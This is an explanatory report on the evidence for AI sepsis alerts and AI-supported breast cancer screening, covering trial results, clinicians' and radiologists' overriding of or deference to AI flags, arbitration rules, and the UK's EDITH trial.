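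Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that patients on wards with the alert were less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published paper for emphasising the relative reduction without discussing whether the absolute reduction was large enough to matter clinically. Still, the SCREEN trial is the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, although it didn't involve AI.

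Trials in emergency departments have mostly measured how quickly patients were treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two. In one, with 598 sepsis patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In the other, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell by only four minutes.

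Seven randomised trials published before SCREEN included 3,409 sepsis patients in total. Their combined odds ratio for death was 0.84, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18, so the alerts might have reduced deaths considerably or increased them slightly. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of mortality and found a similar reduction, with a risk ratio of 0.81 and a narrower interval of 0.71 to 0.91.

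Other hospitals have compared death rates before and after introducing an alert. At UC San Diego, deaths among sepsis patients fell by 17% in relative terms with the COMPOSER tool, according to Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026). *Digital innovation in healthcare* found lower mortality at English hospital trusts after they introduced sepsis screening tools. The reduction was significant at two of three trusts after adjustment for trends that had begun earlier.

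*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), a study of Epic's model at one health system, shows the weakness of such comparisons most clearly. In the first four months after clinicians could see the alerts, 1.21% of inpatients died, while a statistical model built on earlier patients had predicted 1.82%. Deaths from all causes were therefore a third lower than predicted. Sepsis is responsible for about a third of hospital deaths in the US. If the same was true at this health system, the alert would have had to prevent almost every sepsis death to explain the whole difference. Something else probably changed as well, or the prediction was too high.

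### Dismissing alerts and obeying them

Clinician review of these alerts can fail in two opposite ways. Clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because most of the others were false, which is what "alert fatigue" usually means. They may also treat a patient who doesn't have sepsis because a protocol or a manager expects them to act.

The override rate alone can't show whether clinicians are right to dismiss alerts. If six in seven alerts are false, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would dismiss six in seven. The rate has to be compared with the patients' actual condition, and records from the five TREWS hospitals allow a rough comparison for the 28,243 alerts that clinicians judged.

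| Condition according to criteria applied to the records later | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician did not confirm sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 (71%) | 2,233 (29%) |
| No sepsis | 5,256 (25%) | 15,366 (75%) |

The clinicians screened out many false alerts. About 27% of the alerts they reviewed were correct, compared with 51% of those they confirmed. But they failed to confirm 29% of the correct alerts. Some of those patients may not have had sepsis yet when the clinician reviewed the alert.

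Fatigue probably explains some of the rest. Clinicians were less likely to judge an alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, and they wrongly dismissed more alerts on evening and night shifts. Familiarity had the opposite effect. Clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were more likely to answer the next one promptly and less likely to dismiss it wrongly.

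The 5,256 confirmed alerts on patients without sepsis are harder to interpret, because the record entry is the same whatever the doctor's reason for confirming. A doctor may reasonably start antibiotics when she is unsure, because waiting could be fatal. She may also have trusted the software too much, or found it easier to agree than to explain why she disagreed.

Hospitals put pressure on staff to act. Kamran and colleagues point out that a US quality measure for sepsis gives hospitals and clinicians an incentive to treat early. Staff were expected to acknowledge alerts on the SCREEN wards and to hold a huddle at the children's hospital. These rules make both real and false alerts harder to dismiss. Acting on a false alert can harm patients, since unnecessary antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, and a large volume of fluid can be dangerous for someone with heart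 or kidney failure.

Nurses are especially exposed to this pressure because they often see the alert first but usually can't change the protocol or decide on treatment. In an interview with Hagland (2026), Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, discussed sepsis alerts and the work that a new tool can add to a shift. He wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI.

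### Can hospital records reveal deference?

Researchers can't tell from a live system's records whether a clinician deferred to an alert, because the records don't include what she would have done without it. If she orders antibiotics ten minutes after an alert, she may have followed it or been about to order them anyway.

The definition of sepsis is another problem because it depends partly on what clinicians do. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if there was evidence of organ damage and a clinician had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert flags a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, and a doctor who doubts the alert orders the culture and antibiotics anyway, the patient meets the definition and the false alert counts as correct. If a doctor dismisses a correct alert and the patient never gets antibiotics,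 the case doesn't count as sepsis, so the dismissal looks right.

Clinicians look better than they are both when a false alert leads to treatment and when they dismiss a correct one. The first error also makes the software look better than it is, while the second makes it look worse. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated the model's measured accuracy by influencing orders for cultures and antibiotics, though sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four health systems. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

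A hospital could learn more by hiding a random share of alerts and comparing the treatment of patients whose alerts were shown with that of patients whose alerts were hidden. If patients without sepsis got more antibiotics when the alert was shown, the alert must have caused the difference. The researchers would need to diagnose sepsis independently of treatment, for example by having doctors review the records without knowing whose alerts were shown. Many hospitals would hesitate to hide a warning about a deadly disease, but the case for showing it is weaker than its wide use suggests.

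Simulation avoids that risk. Some software, such as the AI Clinician, recommends treatment for patients already known to have sepsis. Researchers can give intensive care doctors this kind of advice about a simulated patient, make some of it unsafe, and count how often the doctors follow it. They would know which advice was wrong, and they could record each doctor's plan before showing the advice. But the doctors wouldn't have a ward full of other patients, a week of repeated false alarms, or a manager questioning them about late antibiotics.

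## How does one human reader plus AI compare with two readers in breast screening?

In many European screening programmes, two people read every mammogram. AI can replace one of them while a radiologist still looks at every woman's images. In a Stockholm study, one radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did, and recalled slightly fewer women. A much larger Swedish trial also had good results, but it used AI differently.

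### Why two people read each mammogram

Early breast cancers can be very hard to see, and a second reader finds some that the first one misses. In the Region of Southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018, first readers had a sensitivity of 63.7%, and double reading raised it to 73.9% with almost no change in specificity (*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*). A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* found that double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300. European guidelines recommend double reading for this reason, although many countries are short of breast radiologists.

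If either reader alone could recall a woman for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, double reading would add one reader's false alarms to the other's. Programmes therefore use arbitration to settle cases on which the two readers disagree. For this, radiologists in Stockholm and Germany hold a consensus discussion about any mammogram that either reader finds suspicious.

In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. No national programme invites all women and organises the readings, so nobody can require or pay for a second reading everywhere. The US may also have less need for second readings. European countries tend to screen less often and recall fewer women, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. More frequent screening gives radiologists an earlier chance to find a cancer they missed,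 and a single reader who recalls women more readily will miss fewer cancers but cause more false alarms.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-read the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. Better reading can therefore lower the interval cancer rate but can't bring it to zero.

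### Who is left to catch what the AI misses?

Studies of AI in breast screening use four main designs, and the chance of finding a cancer that the AI misses differs between them.

| How the programme uses the AI | Who reads the mammograms | Who can catch a cancer that the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader | One radiologist and the AI, separately | One radiologist, who hasn't seen the AI's result |
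| Sorting | One radiologist for low-risk cases, two for the rest | One radiologist if the AI scored the case as low risk |
| Marks or alerts | The usual readers, who see the AI's output at some point | All the usual readers, though the AI may have influenced them |
| Clearing normal cases alone | Nobody, for the cases that the AI clears | Nobody, until the woman notices a symptom or has her next screen |

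The independent design removes one human reading but keeps the AI from influencing the other. Marks and alerts keep both human readings but let the AI influence at least one of them, and in laboratory studies that influence made readers miss more cancers. Sorting can have both drawbacks for a low-risk case, because only one radiologist reads it and may know that the AI rated it as probably normal. Programmes can also combine designs, so "AI-supported screening" may refer to several of them at once.

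### The direct comparison in Stockholm

The Stockholm study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested the independent design. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) covers 55,581 women screened at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial AI read every mammogram. Neither radiologist could see the other's result or the AI's. If any of the three found the mammogram suspicious, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's output in view and decided whether to recall the woman.

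Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found. This paired design compares the combinations on the same women, so none can look better simply because its women had more cancers or more obvious ones.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms flagged | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
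| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. "AI alone" refers only to the first reading, because radiologists still discussed every flagged case.

Of the 269 cancers, 19 were flagged only by the AI and 8 only by the second radiologist, so replacing that radiologist with the AI meant that 11 more cancers were flagged. Dembrower told Karolinska Institutet (2023) that AI and humans "perceive images slightly differently".

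The table also gives a rough measure of how often a radiologist catches cancers the AI misses in real screening. The AI failed to flag 23 of the 269 cancers. The first radiologist, who hadn't seen its output, flagged 15 of these and missed 8, or 35%. The true miss rate must be higher, because the count can't include cancers that all three readers missed. Still, 35% is close to the 29% that Taib's readers missed in the laboratory without AI, and well below the 61% they missed with the AI's output on the screen.

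One radiologist plus AI flagged 21% more mammograms than two radiologists, but the hospital would have recalled 4% fewer women because the consensus discussion dismissed most of the AI's false alarms. The discussion may have dismissed some real cancers too. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that women flagged by the AI may have been recalled too seldom. If so, the study understates how many cancers the AI could help find.

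A paired design can't show whether replacing a radiologist leads to more interval cancers, because every woman benefited from all three readings. It also can't show how radiologists would behave with only AI as the other reader, because each radiologist in the study knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram. Without that colleague, they might read more carefully or rely on the AI to catch what they miss.

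The hospital then replaced one radiologist with AI in 2023. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports 93 cancers among 16,217 women before the change and 154 among 26,629 after it. That is 5.7 and 5.8 cancers per 1,000 women, so detection hardly changed, although the article gives the rates as 4.8 and 5.5. The share of women recalled fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, total reading time fell by 36%, and the waiting time of five to six weeks disappeared. Comparing two periods can't rule out other causes, but there is no sign that the hospital began to find fewer cancers.

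### What the MASAI trial tested

The randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI also sorted the mammograms and showed radiologists its marks, so the trial didn't test what happens when AI simply replaces one of two readers.

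The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall women whose mammograms were in the top 1% of scores, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In both groups, when two radiologists read a mammogram, the second could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region, so the second reading was not fully independent.

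In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 338 cancers in the AI group, 29% more than the 262 in the control group. The number of false alarms was nearly the same (772 and 765). Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group, which matched the trial's interim results. Lång and colleagues had estimated from those interim results, which covered 80,000 women, that the AI would save one radiologist 4.6 months of reading, assuming 50 mammograms an hour.

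The full results came in January 2026, after at least two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. In women with extremely dense breasts, in whom cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

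Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% met that criterion. For a programme that wants to save radiologists' time, this matters more than whether AI lowers the rate, because it makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely even with 44% fewer readings.

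### Using automation bias on purpose

Most designs try to keep the AI from influencing radiologists too much, but Lång and colleagues wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low, and to search harder when they knew it was high.

The interim results show how differently the scores divided the cancers.

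| AI score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Readings per mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | Two |

In the group with a score of 10, one woman in 14 had cancer. In the lowest-scoring group, a radiologist had to read about 5,000 mammograms to find one cancer. That radiologist worked alone, knew the score was low and had no AI marks to look at. These conditions, and the rarity of cancer in this group, make it hard to catch a cancer that the AI has missed. But there were probably few such cancers, and the trial's interval cancer results suggest that the extra attention to high scores at least made up for the weaker check on low ones.

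The radiologists also often overrode high AI scores. They were supposed to treat mammograms scoring in the top 1% as cancer unless they had a clear reason not to, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the AI group's 1,110.

A better AI could reduce the number of cancers that only one person reads. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figure stayed at about 45%, so the newer version was no better at recognising cancers that two people had not detected.

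### Larger numbers from Germany and Denmark

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, the largest of these studies, in which 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's screening programme. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use AI. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms "normal". It also had a "safety net", which showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious, and only if the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area.

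Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and the recall rate was about the same. These figures depend on a large statistical correction, because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before deciding which viewer to use. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest. Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.0, while recalls were 16% higher with AI. Eisemann and colleagues checked the correction in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed this correction.

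PRAIM is the best source on which errors the AI and the radiologists each caught. In the AI group, the AI's safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal.

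People caught only 20 of the AI's mistakes, but it may have made many others. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. Some of the difference is sensible because the tagged mammograms were easier, but a quicker reading is also less likely to find a cancer that the AI missed. Follow-up would be needed to find out how many interval cancers appeared among the women whose mammograms were tagged normal.

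Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. The programme would have missed those 20 cancers, but detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI and recalls 15% lower. The Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that 1.8% of screen-detected cancers were among the 70% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores. A programme that cleared those mammograms automatically would miss about one in 55 of the cancers its readers now find.

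*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared women screened in Denmark before and after AI was introduced. Hall (2024), in *Use of Mammography AI Leads to 12 Percent CDR Increase*, gives the results for nearly 119,000 women. Cancer detection rose by 12%, recalls fell by 20%, and radiologists had about a third less reading to do. The share of invasive cancers measuring 1 centimetre or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. As in MASAI, the Danish system combined sorting with decision support.

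Simulations have tested replacing one reader with AI on many more women than ScreenTrustCAD did. The study from Southern Denmark replaced the first reader with AI on 257,671 stored mammograms. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports a similar simulation of 275,900 cases from two countries. In that simulation, one reader plus AI was at least as good as two readers on sensitivity, specificity and recalls, and would have cut the human workload by 30% to 45%. But the share of cases going to arbitration would have risen from 3.3% to 12.3%. If only the AI flagged a woman, nobody had recalled her at the time, so researchers can't tell what the arbitrators would have decided or what further tests would have shown.

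### Is it the AI, the independence or the sorting?

Sorting mammograms reduces radiologists' work, but it can't find extra cancers by itself. If anything, screening should miss a few more cancers when more than nine in ten mammograms lose their second reader. Sorting may still help detection indirectly by grouping the mammograms most likely to show cancer, so that radiologists expect to find it there.

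Cancer detection rose by 4% in ScreenTrustCAD, where the radiologists read without seeing the AI's output, and by 29% in MASAI and 17.6% in PRAIM, where they saw it. Independent reading therefore doesn't explain the larger gains either. Showing radiologists the AI's findings seems to help them find more cancers overall, even if it makes them worse at catching the ones the AI misses.

In South Korea's AI-STREAM study, described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist read each mammogram with AI support, with no double reading or sorting. The detection rate was 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, a 13.8% increase, and recalls didn't change significantly. The US also relies on single readers, so this result is more relevant there than any of the European ones.

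The percentages are a poor guide to which design is best, because the studies used different software, on different women, with radiologists who had different habits. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculated an average for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advised against using it, because the three addressed different questions. The gain also depends on the AI's threshold. Before ScreenTrustCAD began, Dembrower and colleagues chose a threshold at which, on old mammograms, a radiologist and AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. A lower threshold would probably have found more cancers and left more false alarms to dismiss in the consensus discussion.

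The most likely explanation is that the software performs as well as a second radiologist and misses partly different cancers from the first. Hiding its output preserves the radiologist's ability to catch its errors, while showing it helps the radiologist find the cancers it has detected. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly. A trial could do so by giving every woman one radiologist and the same AI, and randomly assigning whether the radiologist sees the AI's result before or after recording an opinion. Lauritzen's team planned to estimate the separate effects of sorting and decision support in the Danish data, according to EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy*.

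### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She gains nothing from the diagnosis but may have surgery, radiotherapy or years of medication. The risk is greatest with in situ cancers, in which the abnormal cells haven't invaded the surrounding tissue, because some of these cancers never become invasive.

PRAIM gives the most cause for concern about overdiagnosis. AI was associated with one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a statement by an expert panel, interprets this as a sign of real benefit. But 33 of the 53 extra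 invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, so some overdiagnosis remains possible.

The trial's own numbers show how much is still unknown. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which gives the two sensitivities:

With AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Chance could explain part of the gap, since the groups may not have started with exactly the same number of cancers. If they did, about 65 women had cancers that would otherwise have been found later, perhaps at their next screen, or never. Detecting any of these cancers raises sensitivity, so a rise in sensitivity could reflect earlier detection, overdiagnosis or both.

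The next round of screening could show whether the AI was finding cancers early or finding harmless ones. Early detection should leave women in the AI group with fewer cancers in that round, especially large ones, whereas if the AI found harmless cancers, both groups should have about the same number. The interval cancers are weak evidence for early detection. The AI group had fewer that were larger than 2 centimetres (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these figures without a statistical test.

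AI-supported reading may be weaker at finding invasive lobular cancers. In MASAI, it found more cancers of most kinds but fewer of these, 31 compared with 40 without AI. The difference could easily be chance. Lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than the most common type to appear between screenings. Hernström and colleagues mention a Spanish study with the same pattern, also in small numbers, and an earlier study that found no sign that the AI gave lobular cancers low scores.

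### The trials of 2026

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial that researchers reported at the end of 2026. The trial tested a fifth way to use AI, in which the AI selected women with a negative mammogram whom it rated at high risk. Those who then had an MRI scan were more than five times less likely to have what the researchers called an "early detection failure". The AI added a further test after the human readers had finished, so the trial did not test whether AI can replace one of them.

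According to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026), the UK's EDITH trial is to test whether software can replace the second reader, with 700,000 women at 30 screening sites. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't solve the immediate shortage of radiologists. At MASAI's rates, 700,000 women would have more than 1,100 interval cancers within two years, compared with about 175 in MASAI. That should be enough to show whether a programme misses more cancers when only one person reads each mammogram.

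## Who decides when the AI and the reader disagree, and what do screening programmes allow?

When AI replaces one of two readers in breast screening, it can flag a woman for recall but can't recall her on its own. If the human reader disagrees, other people arbitrate. When the AI flags a cancer that the human reader missed, the woman therefore benefits only if the arbitrators accept the flag.

### From a flag to a decision

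In the UK, a case with one human reader and an AI would go through these steps:

1. The reader looks at the mammogram and records "recall" or "no recall".
2. The AI scores the same images. A score above a set threshold counts as "recall".
3. If neither flags the woman, she gets a normal result and nobody else looks at the images.
4. If only one of them flags her, the case goes to arbitration.
5. If both flag her, some services recall her immediately and others send the case to arbitration anyway.
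6. In arbitration, a third expert or a panel looks at the images and makes the final decision.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. Three arbitrated only disagreements, and two arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. If an AI is the second reader and only disagreements are arbitrated, a recall that the reader and the AI agree on takes effect without a second person. If every proposed recall is arbitrated, the arbitrators can overrule both of them. Arbitrators can also side with the AI against a reader who has correctly spotted a cancer, if they are reassured that the AI didn't flag it.

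Arbitrators usually know which opinion came from the AI, and this affects how they treat it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed a first reading by either an AI or a colleague, and the researchers randomly chose whether to tell them which it was. The radiologists corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague, mainly because they dismissed the AI's false alarms. However, they also dismissed 13 of its correct marks. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

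### One reader plus Google's AI

Simulations can't show how arbitrators respond to the AI's flags, so Lucy Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate stored cases. *Nature Cancer* published the study in March 2026. Google built the AI, and two of its employees, Xi and Golden, describe the study in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026).

The study used the records of 45,602 women from two NHS screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. It compared the two original readers with the first reader plus the AI. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs as a real panel would, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it under each service's own rules. For the AI comparison, they saw the first reader's opinion, the AI's result and the areas it had marked.

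Sensitivity and specificity after arbitration were no worse with the AI than with two human readers, within the margin allowed. The number of human readings fell by an estimated 46% rather than by half, because 8.7% of cases, such as those of women with breast implants, still needed two human readers. Readers' time fell less, by 36% to 44%, because arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading.

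The AI also created more disagreements, and arbitrations rose by 142% at one service and 22% at the other, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026). The larger increase was probably at the service that arbitrated only disagreements, because it had fewer arbitrations to begin with. Some NHS services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so replacing a radiographer with AI could leave the radiologists with more work.

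Kelly and colleagues, many of whom also work for Google, tested the AI without arbitrators on the mammograms of 115,973 women at the five services. The AI flagged 54.1% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, while the first human readers flagged 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because they count cancers that weren't found until years later. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening found at the time.

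It also flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers (about 84 of 336) and a similar share of the cancers found at the next screen three years later. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI raised detection before arbitration by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on the service's arbitration rule. In Warren's study, where people arbitrated, the two approaches performed about equally well. Arbitration seems to have removed much of the AI's advantage, although the studies covered different sets of services, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

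### Correct flags that arbitrators rejected

In Warren's study, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Most of these were interval cancers or cancers found at the next screen, which are hard to see on the earlier mammogram.

Kelly and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of that number. Two of their services had 731 cancers among 45,653 women, and the AI flagged about 61% of those cancers, or roughly 446. Warren's data cover nearly the same number of women, so the cases probably came from the same two services. If so, the arbitrators rejected about one in five of the AI's correct flags. They rejected a larger share of the correct flags that reached them, because at one service women flagged by both the reader and the AI didn't go to arbitration.

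The simulation shows how much depends on the arbitrators. One reader plus the AI flagged 231 cancers that two human readers missed, and missed 40 that two human readers flagged. If arbitrators would have accepted all 40 of those:

Net gain in cancers = 231 × (share of the AI's extra cancers that arbitrators accept) − 40

With the AI, the programme finds 191 more cancers if arbitrators accept all the extra ones the AI flags, and about 75 more if they accept half. If they accept fewer than about one in six, the programme finds fewer cancers than it did with two human readers. In the laboratory studies of mammogram readers, the main danger was relying too much on the AI when it marked nothing, but in arbitration, relying on it too little can also lead to deaths.

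The arbitrators weren't necessarily careless. In Kelly's study, only about one in seven of the women the AI flagged were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, and the share must be lower among those the first reader had cleared. When the AI flagged a woman with an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases but the cancer itself in only 58.1%. An arbitrator who dismissed a flag because the marked spot looked harmless may have been right about that spot, even though the decision counts as a mistake in the study. It is also impossible to know whether further tests at the time would have found the cancer.

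Evidence from real screening also suggests that people discount the AI's flags. In Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists could see the AI's output during their consensus discussion. AuntMinnie breaks down the results by who or what had flagged the mammogram.

| Flagged by | Women recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
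| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist. Even so, multiplying the two columns gives about 1 detected cancer per 100 flags for the AI alone, twice the 0.5 for a single radiologist. The high cancer rate among the AI's recalls is therefore probably not only a result of the radiologists accepting its most obvious findings. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, planned to use interval cancers to find out whether the discussions had wrongly dismissed more cancers flagged by the AI than by radiologists.

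*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* interprets quick dismissals more favourably. In this study, GEMINI, the AI flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human review. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the flagged cases after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which can show that a suspicious area hasn't changed for years. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. The paper concludes that the readers were willing and able to override the AI. That may be right, but readers who had stopped taking the flags seriously would also have been quick, and only follow-up of the 1,290 women they didn't recall can show which explanation is correct.

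The AI's threshold matters because arbitrators who see too many false flags may start to expect them. Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI on 9,266 new cases in London without affecting anyone's care. They had set the threshold using mammograms from about 2016, but by 2023 services were using newer machines. In the first weeks the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After an adjustment, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. If the AI had been in real use, arbitrators would have seen many false alarms in those first weeks.

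### How many people must look?

Device law determines whether a company can sell a mammogram AI, but the screening programme decides how many people must read each image. Sweden and Denmark have gone furthest in reducing that number. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, one radiologist and an AI have read the mammograms since 2023, and radiologists still decide whom to recall. The Danish system sorts mammograms by risk, so low-risk ones need only one radiologist.

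German rules call for two physicians to read each mammogram, so radiologists in the PRAIM study could use AI as an aid but not as a replacement for either reader. European guidelines also recommend double reading, because a second reader finds cancers the first one misses. That reason doesn't by itself rule out AI as the second reader, since AI also finds some of those cancers. But a programme that uses AI this way also has to make sure that somebody acts on what the AI finds.

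Kelly and colleagues explain that the NHS Breast Screening Programme requires two human readers. Changing that would take more than a new guideline. At the time of their research, the national screening software couldn't record an AI's result automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI didn't give. Eight of the nine services they interviewed used paper to keep track of which reading came next, and staff valued this as a check that women received the correct results.

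The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) advises the government on screening. UK NSC reports that a review it commissioned in 2021 found the evidence "insufficient in quality and quantity" to recommend AI for reading mammograms. In 2023 the committee sponsored a call for a prospective study of how medical staff would interact with AI and how it would affect women's health. UK NSC (2023) expected new research to change its position and promised to update it.

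The UK government sounded more certain when it announced the EDITH trial in *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. It said the technology enables one specialist to do "safely and efficiently" what now takes two, and could free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists for other work. The trial is meant to test whether one specialist is enough.

### What EDITH will test

The EDITH trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. It plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). This is slightly fewer than the 700,000 in news reports. The researchers randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three groups, so each group should include about 220,000 women. Each centre uses one AI product, also chosen at random.

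| Group | Who reads the mammogram | What goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | Two people | Cases selected under the usual rules |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI | Disagreements |
| AI sorts first | One person if the AI rates the risk as low, two if high, all knowing its rating | Disagreements, and every case with a very high AI score |

At least one person looks at every mammogram, and at least two people make the "final decisions about cancer detection". The second safeguard can't cover everyone, because when a single reader and the AI both clear a woman, only that reader has looked at her images. In practice, having two people decide protects women better from unnecessary recalls than from missed cancers.

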